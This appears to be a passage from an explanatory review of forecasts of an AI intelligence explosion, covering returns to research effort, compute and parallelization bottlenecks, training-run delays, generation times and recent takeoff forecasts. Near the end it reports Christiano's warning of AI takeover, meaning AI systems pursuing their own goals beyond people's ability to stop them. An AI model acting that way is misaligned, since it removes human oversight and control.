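The most serious problem is that compute grew very quickly throughout the period. The number of researchers grew too, so it is hard to tell whether researchers or compute caused an improvement. Some algorithms also need scale to be useful. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small ones when they don't. If developers discovered good algorithms partly because they kept getting more chips, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

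This effect could be very large. Tadepalli cites an experiment in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without certain innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. Changes that help equally at any scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6 over those 11 years. Comparing that slower gain with the recent growth in AI companies' staff would put r at about 0.1. That is surely too pessimistic for a company that already has a huge number of chips, since its researchers could still find new methods that work well at that scale. But it suggests that growing compute greatly raised the historical estimates of r.

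A related worry is that experiments also use compute. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute contributes two thirds of research output, and automation multiplies only the labour, all their estimates fall by a factor of three, to below 1.

The estimates of r may also be too low. Most cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, and leave out later improvements such as fine-tuning and better tools. Eth and Davidson report that one such improvement often helps more on some tasks than a fivefold increase in training compute. Chan and colleagues add that one brilliant researcher may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones can't. If so, making AI researchers smarter would help more than the equation allows.

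When researchers measure effort by counting papers, their choice of which papers to include can raise or lower the estimate of r. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea that owes a lot to work on computer vision, but a count of papers on language would leave that work out. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than the AI companies have. If so, including it would mean that the same progress took less growth in effort, which would raise the estimate of r.

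Another mismatch is that most of the data measure how much compute it takes to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute it takes to run one. Eth and Davidson expect training and running models to become more efficient at about the same rate, because many improvements help with both. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether research effort yields equal gains in both.

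Even a perfect estimate of r might not apply to an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested the equation in settings where research effort and productivity grew by a few percent a year, not by factors of ten. The equation also implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress almost at once, which is unrealistic because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

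### Millions of automated researchers

The value of r determines what happens after AI takes over the research, but the handover itself could cause a big jump in speed. If a company's AI could do its researchers' work, the company could run far more copies of it than the thousands of people it employs now.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimates how many workers OpenAI's chips could replace on tasks that AI can already do. It divides the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's models can produce in a day by the number a person would need to produce for a day's work.

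OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running models. From this and from the number of messages that ChatGPT was sending, the researchers estimated that it could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. They had two ways to estimate a day's work:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by that gives 80 million workers.
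- On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

Combining the two gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Chan and colleagues made a similar estimate for AI research. They divided 10 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI by 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, a figure based on a test of AI research tasks. The result is 20 million researchers, and they allow for a factor of ten in either direction.

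These figures assume that AI as good as an expert will cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company will stop using its chips to serve customers. The first assumption may well be wrong. Eth and Davidson point out that early systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect the cost to fall quickly after that.

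It is also unclear how much a far larger workforce would speed up progress. If the number of researchers rose a thousandfold, progress would be about 32 times faster with a λ of 0.5 and about 16,000 times faster with a λ of 1.40. The size of the second figure is one more reason to distrust a λ of 1.40. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that progress could be limited by how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work and combine the results.

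The 17-month example leaves out this initial jump, since its first doubling happens at today's pace. When the jump is included, r matters less in the short run. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. If the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, the first year would bring about five years of progress at today's rate, and the second only about a year and a half. An r below 1 rules out sustained acceleration, but governments could still face a year or two of very fast progress.

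### More researchers or better ones?

The equation adds all research labour into one total, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that this can't be right for AI research, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could together do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, if a model can't do some essential part of the research, running a million copies of it won't get that part done.

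Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so doing one extremely well only partly makes up for doing another badly.

If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on more of the tasks in research, the tasks left to people limit progress. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can make up for another, even unlimited compute would raise research output to no more than about 370 times what people could produce alone. If tasks can't make up for one another at all, the limit is ten times.

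If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them. The supply of AI labour doesn't grow, and a fixed workforce slows down as ideas get harder to find. A software intelligence explosion therefore has two conditions, and rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labour > 1

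capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research labour) > 1

σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can substitute for another. It is 0 if they can't substitute at all, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61.

Tadepalli combined four published estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to a study of how quickly the compute needed to answer a set of graduate-level science questions had fallen. The combined estimate is that efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year. The number of staff at the leading AI companies doubled about 1.24 times a year, so the efficiency returns are 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

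Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, which estimate the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to software and estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that had still needed people. From these figures, Tadepalli estimates the capability returns at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

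The 60 percent figure comes from a curve fitted to only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. Fitting the curve to every task longer than one hour would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4, as would setting σ to 0. Either change alone would leave the returns above the threshold, but both together would reduce them to about 0.5. So capability looks like the easier condition to meet, but by a smaller margin than if the returns were 3.45.

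Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing inputs at random from plausible ranges, to see how the uncertainties combine. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the runs, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect weak data about the past. A more useful result is that the outcome depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

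The objection about the students still partly applies to this model. Within a single task, Tadepalli still treats excellent work as equivalent to adequate work at a lower cost. An AI that chose what to research better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, although other forecasters expect this skill to matter a great deal. People also always keep some of the tasks in this model, so it can show whether progress would speed up while AI was taking over the research, but not what would happen once AI could do all of it, as in the 17-month example.

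How far r is above 1 matters as much as whether it is above 1. To show this, we put Tadepalli's efficiency returns into Chan and colleagues' calculation, with λ set to 1 and the first doubling still taking 4.5 months. At 1.07, progress takes more than seven years and about 50 doublings to become ten times faster. Those doublings would make software more than a million billion times better, so it would almost certainly hit some limit first. Until then, the acceleration would be hard to distinguish from steady progress. At 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's interval, progress becomes ten times faster in about a year.

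## What could slow the loop: compute, unautomated tasks or waiting time?

The equation behind the 17-month example has only one input, research labour, so it leaves out other limits. A real AI company also needs chips to test its ideas. AI may remain unable to do some of the company's research for years, and a large training run takes months however many researchers there are. Any of these could hold back a software intelligence explosion even if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1.

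### Compute for experiments

If a company's supply of researchers grows a thousandfold while its stock of chips stays the same, how much research speeds up depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, researchers who design their experiments more carefully can run fewer of them. Labour and compute are complements if neither is much use without the other, like buses and drivers.

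Here is a simple case of complements, with K for research compute and L for research labour:

research output = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If K and L both start at 1, output is also 1. If only L grows, 0.5/L shrinks towards zero but 0.5/K stays at 0.5, so even unlimited labour can only double output.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are labour and compute, rather than research tasks as in Tadepalli's model. In the formula above, σ is 0.5. The table compares that formula with two similar ones in which σ is higher, so labour and compute replace each other more easily.

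| Labour (compute stays at 1) | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 266 |

The three cases hardly differ when labour doubles, so a company could hire for years without learning which case applied. The ceiling of 2 assumes a weight of 0.5 on compute. If the weight were 0.1, the ceiling would be 10. A shortage of compute could therefore still allow one large jump in research speed, but not sustained acceleration.

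Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure σ at AI companies, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated staff numbers, average pay, research compute and the price of renting chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute could replace labour.

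On this measure, the estimated σ is 2.58. This means that when pay doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee, so compute and employees are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, counting experiments instead of raw compute. An idea for improving the largest models may need to be tested on a model of nearly the same size. As these models grew enormously, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. That suggests they couldn't replace experiments with staff. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

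The two estimates give opposite answers about an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. In terms of the exponents λ (how much adding researchers helps) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find), Whitfill and Wu's conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, an explosion needs λ to be larger than β, which is the familiar condition that r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's share of research.
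- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. So if σ is 2.58, whether an explosion happens depends on r, but if σ is near zero, an explosion is very unlikely whatever r is.

The data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, even though they wanted to measure its effect. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

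The first estimate is also uncertain. When the price of compute was calculated another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the results of its checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though too close to it to rule out a value above 1.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

AI developers already train small models to predict how larger ones will perform. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this gives only a one-time gain, because labour soon outgrows the larger number of experiments too. To remove the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Chan and colleagues find it plausible that more research would improve these predictions, and suggest that companies could also pursue methods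 that need less compute or advances that need no experiments.

A company that tested ideas only on small models could discard those that, like the transformer, show their advantage only at scale. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The company will probably use the same improvement to train a more capable frontier model, and its experiments will then have to be informative about that model.

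AI researchers disagree about how much compute would slow the loop. It came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, from 2026. Some researchers thought engineers would find ways to get more compute, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. The best test would be to vary how much labour and compute research teams get and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of this kind.

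A similar problem with data came up in five of the interviews. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress. The research organisation Forethought argues in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* that more data isn't essential, since better software can get the same ability from less data. Better data is harder to do without, because developers can pay experts to demonstrate human skills but not skills that no person has. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it, because models can already learn superhuman skills from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers, and AI research has many such problems.

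### Tasks that AI can't do

A research project might need 60 days of coding and 40 days of deciding what to try and judging the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 46 days instead of 100. Another tenfold speedup in coding saves only about five more days, bringing the total to 40.6. Judgement then takes up more than 98 percent of the time, and even instant coding would save only another 0.6 days.

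To get the project down to about 20 days, AI has to take over half of the judgement, and to get it down to 10 days, half of what remains. If AI does its share almost instantly, research speed doubles each time the human share halves. Regularly halving the human share would therefore have the same effect as regularly doubling the research staff, which has so far helped to keep AI progress steady. For progress to keep accelerating, each halving has to take less time than the one before.

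The researchers in the 2026 interviews often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out. Two of them said that AI can produce any number of ideas, but somebody still has to tell the good ones from the bad. If that's right, a company with millions of AI researchers could end up with more proposals than its people or chips could sort through.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that fast enough automation can in principle overcome such bottlenecks. They model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design better chips, for example, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second, economic loop. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together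 are stronger than diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

Their basic model has no bottleneck from the remaining human tasks because it assumes that doubling AI labour always raises output by the same percentage, as in the middle case (σ = 1) of the table above. Without that assumption, they explain in their World Commerce Review article, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, each further increase in AI labour matters less as it becomes plentiful, and growth trails off. In the formula for complements, 1 percent more labour raises output by 0.5 percent at the start, but by only 0.01 percent once labour has reached 99.

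Davidson and his co-authors show that AI can offset this drag by taking over new tasks quickly enough. But Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will hold back the rest. The result covers both hardware and software, so it doesn't show that an explosion could happen on a fixed stock of chips. The article adds that if the loops are only just strong enough, the effects could take many decades to appear.

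Charles Jones, who proposed the research equation in 1995, and Christopher Tonetti are more cautious about the economy as a whole. They estimate that about half of past economic growth came from automation, but that growth was still gradual because people had to do the tasks that improved slowly. In a webinar for Princeton's Markus' Academy, they concluded that AI may eventually cause explosive growth, but that these slow tasks could delay it by about 75 years. Their estimate applies much less to AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers.

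### Too many researchers at once

Even AI that could do every research task might not be able to put all of its copies to work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that there must be a limit to how much extra researchers can speed up progress, although the usual equation doesn't include one. In his example of a factory that makes robots, no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

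Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research a field can usefully do at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology: tools for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results, such as software that manages teams of AI agents. He thinks these tools have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more than the ceiling did. Automation could reverse this by making researchers plentiful very quickly.

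What happens then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research labour, the usual models are right about an explosion.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

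AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy starts with the same knowledge as the others and can read their code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

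Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion, but he objects to inferring one, and especially its date, from past estimates of r alone. In his model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents start repeating one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

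### Waiting for training runs

Some of the delay comes from training time rather than coordination. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, so a company can't do all the steps at once to finish sooner. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest runs can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, even millions of AI researchers would get only about four attempts a year.

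Companies have ways round this. They can keep improving one model through post-training, the later stages of training that shape its skills, or give it better tools without retraining it. They can also use gains in training efficiency to make runs shorter. If software needs half as much compute as before, the same chips can produce an equally good model in half the time. But the company can't then use the same gain to make the model better. Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far either approach can go.

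In a 2025 research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration but not prevent it. In his simulations, an explosion took about three times as long with retraining if the first training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30 days. Unless he chose very extreme values for the other inputs, the explosion lasted more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second.

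His mathematical analysis gave shorter delays because he assumed that companies would already have made their training runs very short by the time the explosion began. The delay may therefore depend a good deal on how long runs are just before full automation. The note is rough, and Forethought warns that it has less confidence in the methods than usual.

### Why infinite growth needs ever-shorter generations

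In Solomonoff's example of computers that design faster computers, the equation gives infinite speed after four years. Ord shows that this kind of result depends on the generation time, his term for the time it takes one AI system to help produce a better one. The usual equations leave this out and treat improvement as continuous, so that even the tiniest gain immediately helps to produce the next.

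Suppose, for example, that software quality A starts at 1 and that each generation takes three months and adds A² to it. A rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over the first year, then to 3,263,442 after 15 months, but it remains finite at every later date. If the same improvement happened continuously, with dA/dt equal to A² and time measured in three-month units, A would reach infinity after three months.

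In this example, A's doubling time falls from three months in the first generation to about eight days in the fifth, and it keeps falling towards zero. Each year still contains only four generations, and each adds a finite amount, so A is finite at any date, even though many people would take the falling doubling time as a sign of growth towards infinity.

The result is different if each generation is shorter than the last. Suppose the first lasts 6 months, the second 3, the third 1.5, and so on. However many we add up, the total never exceeds 12 months.

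| Generations completed | Months elapsed, three months each | Months elapsed, each half as long | Length of the latest halved generation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 months |
| 4 | 12 | 11.25 | about 3 weeks |
| 8 | 24 | 11.95 | about 34 hours |
| 20 | 60 | 11.99999 | about 30 seconds |

An infinite number of generations would fit within the year, so A would pass every finite level before the year ended even if each generation added only 1 to it. Ord proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote, meaning that A goes to infinity by a definite date, only if the lengths of all the generations add up to a finite time and the improvements add up to an infinite amount.

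Even if generation times fall towards zero, infinitely many generations may not fit into a finite time. If the nth generation took 6/n months, the first five would last 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months. A million generations would take about seven years, but the total would grow without limit as more were added.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could make generations arbitrarily short. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that gives it tools and instructions. But repeatedly improving that software without changing the AI model would soon stop helping much. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing the next generation of chip-making machines can take decades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model of self-improvement, in which the length of the development cycle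 limits acceleration once research is fast enough. It also finds that companies that share improvements could accelerate together even if none could do so alone.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the usual equation, growth is exponential if the growth exponent p is 1, and A reaches infinity in a finite time if p is even slightly above 1. Ord points out that other equations give growth between these two. His main example is:

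dA/dt = A log A

Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is log A. When A grows from 10 to 100, log A doubles, and so does the growth rate. Getting from 100 to 10,000 takes twice as many doublings as getting from 10 to 100, but A is now growing twice as fast, so it takes the same time. A therefore goes from 10 to 100, 10,000, 100 million and 10 million billion at equal intervals. This eventually overtakes any exponential, but A is never infinite on any date. If p is above 1, each squaring of A eventually takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total.

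Ord suggests that growth of this kind could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another's work. He admits that this would be a narrow special case in a continuous model, since duplicated work or harder problems could easily cancel the effect. But if generations have a minimum length, growth is normally faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite whenever the improvement per generation grows faster than A.

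Ord finds another scenario quite plausible, in which each generation improves on the last by a fixed percentage. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and progress accelerates. When they can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and later levels off as the software approaches some limit. If each generation is 10 percent better, three-month generations improve the software by 46 percent a year. One-week generations would make it about 140 times better each year, even with no further acceleration.

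Outsiders would find it hard to tell from growth rates alone which course AI was on. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, it would seem to be heading for infinity. If that pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never become infinite. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models learn from problems with checkable answers.

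## How many months or years do the forecasts give?

Recent forecasts of how long takeoff will last mostly range from a few months to a few years. They are hard to compare because forecasters use different start and end points, and some give only a date for superintelligence.

Several of the forecasts build on Davidson's 2023 report, which estimated that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20 percent of cognitive tasks to doing all of them, and up to another year to reach superintelligence. Davidson used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train AI that could do every task, and he also estimated how much less would be enough for 20 percent. He then modeled how quickly higher spending, better chips and partly automated research would close the gap.

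With his inputs, the model gave 2040 for human-level AI. But compute and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Forecasters now rely more on two newer models, one that starts at full automation of AI research and one that follows AI from automated coding to superintelligence.

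### Simulating the first year of automated research

Davidson and a colleague, Houlden, built the first of these for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagined an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems, all as capable as the researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips. The simulation needs four inputs:

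- **The initial speed-up.** This is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8.
- **The returns to research effort, r.** The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, slightly above the threshold for acceleration.
- **The distance to the limits of software.** Davidson and Houlden put this at 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.
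- **The gain from extra researchers.** Doubling the amount of research labour makes progress between 11 and 52 percent faster, with a middle value of 23 percent.

For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden cite a survey in which five researchers estimated how much such AI would speed up AI progress overall. The answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so they convert this to 10 times for software alone. When the researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, such as having fewer bugs or running smaller experiments, they got 28 times. A simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 because weaker AI would probably have made the easiest improvements already.

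They started with Epoch AI's estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because efficient training also produces more capable models, then raised it to 4 to include post-training. They then cut it to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because some past discoveries had depended on ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limits by 2030. The final figure is close to the first only because these large, uncertain adjustments nearly cancel out.

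Estimating the limits of software involves even more guesswork. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ calculations, and Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to automate research will take 10²⁸. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a ten-thousandfold improvement. They allow for further gains because software could learn better than people do, for example by studying far more material of much higher quality. In the simulation, r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches the limit, so any acceleration eventually ends.

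They ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60 percent of the runs, AI made more than three years of progress in less than one year, and in about 20 percent it made more than ten. In about 40 percent, it made three years of progress in four months. For comparison, OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

With every input at its middle value, their formula gives about 4.4 years of progress in the fastest 12 months. The table varies one input at a time to show which matters most.

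| Input changed | Years of progress at its lowest value | Years of progress at its highest value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Returns to research effort (r) | 1.0 | 11 |
| Initial speed-up | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Gain from extra researchers | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The returns to research effort, r, make the biggest difference. When r is 3.6, software reaches its assumed limit, 11 years of progress away, before the year is over. The distance to the limit matters little at the middle value of r, but when r is high, that distance determines how much progress software makes in the year. A software intelligence explosion of more than ten years' progress requires both a high r and a distant limit, so the simulation rarely produces one.

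The simulation also assumes that σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute, is 1. If σ is lower, the 60 percent estimate is too high. On the other hand, the company would probably keep buying chips during the year, and the simulation leaves out the progress these would bring.

### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) described a future in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a single year, 2027. They considered that year the most likely, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

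*AI 2027* relied less on r. It estimated how long people would need to develop each more advanced kind of AI without AI's help, and then how much AI would speed up the work. For example, if a step would take people five years and AI makes research five times faster, the step takes one year. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gave a roughly 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the one in *AI 2027*.

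In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted, on the measures that could be checked. At that rate, the takeoff would last about a year and a half instead of one year, running from late 2027 to mid-2029 at the latest. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

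By then, the AI Futures Project had replaced the method behind the scenario. Its new model, published in December 2025, has four main milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** can do all of an AI company's coding.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** can do all of its AI research, including deciding what to try.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
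- **Superintelligence** is further above the best people than they are above a typical professional. The gap has to be twice as large, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Between the first two milestones, progress depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments and learning from the results. An AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, which matters a lot when chips are scarce. Progress accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, progress may slow down before superintelligence, and the company will need more compute to get there.

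Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, ran it with his own estimates and got a 26 percent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance of doing so in under three. In his forecast, he raised these to 30 and 60 percent because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the rest of the economy.

Daniel Kokotajlo expected the takeoff to last about one year. According to the AI Futures Project, his forecast differs from Lifland's mainly because they disagree about how quickly AI's research taste will improve. Kokotajlo's estimate for this input was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Changing only that number in Kokotajlo's version lengthens the takeoff from 1 year to 1.75.

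The forecast dates changed more than the forecast lengths. The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mostly because it included a smaller AI speedup of research before that point. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

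In August, the group added a way to estimate the arrival date of an Automated Coder from uplift, which is how many times more productive AI makes programmers. As *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains, Kokotajlo guessed that AI had doubled programmers' productivity, that the gain above normal was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make programmers 20 times as productive. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

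The same update made the takeoff part of the model slower, because the earlier version had left out the time a company needs to retrain its models with new methods. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume developers go as fast as they technically can, with no delay from regulation or from a company choosing to wait.

### Why forecasts changed in November 2026

The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, days after METR reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, probably mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

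The forecasters reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that AI company employees report gave mid-2028. When they ran their full model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress, the median was February 2027.

They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. That implies a good chance that AI would match the top experts in almost every other field only months after AI research is automated.

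Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings are evidence only about the automation of AI research. To match experts in other fields, AI may need data that it can get only by working in those fields, and an AI company that works faster can't necessarily collect that data any sooner. Someone who expected progress to stall for lack of such data therefore has no reason to change their mind. This is a strong objection to the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but not to the one for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

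Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also changed his mind, but by less than the AI Futures Project. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. METR's report made him much more confident about the first step and a bit more confident about the third. He changed his view of the second only slightly, because a shortage of compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace. He now thinks accelerating progress is more likely than he did before, but says it "could still go either way".

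### What researchers and individual forecasters expect

Surveys of AI researchers are a poor guide to the length of takeoff, because their best-known results are arrival dates. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also notes that answers to the 2023 survey with median dates of 2047 and 2116 depended heavily on whether researchers were asked for the probability of a milestone by a certain year or the year by which it would reach a certain probability. The two questions should produce consistent answers, so many respondents probably had no settled view.

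Forecasting panels have similar limits. After the 2021 debate, Metaculus forecasters gave a 69 percent chance of a slow takeoff, as defined by Christiano's test. That forecast is compatible with AI taking either months or years to go from human level to superintelligence.

In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Christiano gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence would exist within a year if developers didn't slow down. He meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. If it did arrive that soon and world output then doubled within a year, takeoff would count as fast by the economic test he proposed in 2018.

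He also said in a lecture that month that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells's *Driverless* (2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. A takeover is a different event from the arrival of superintelligence, and the three years are counted from the lecture, not from human-level AI.

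Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) explains a change of mind over about three months. AI that matches the best AI researchers now seems to Patel at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and finds 2027 plausible. Patel calls this "superintelligence", although it is closer to the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

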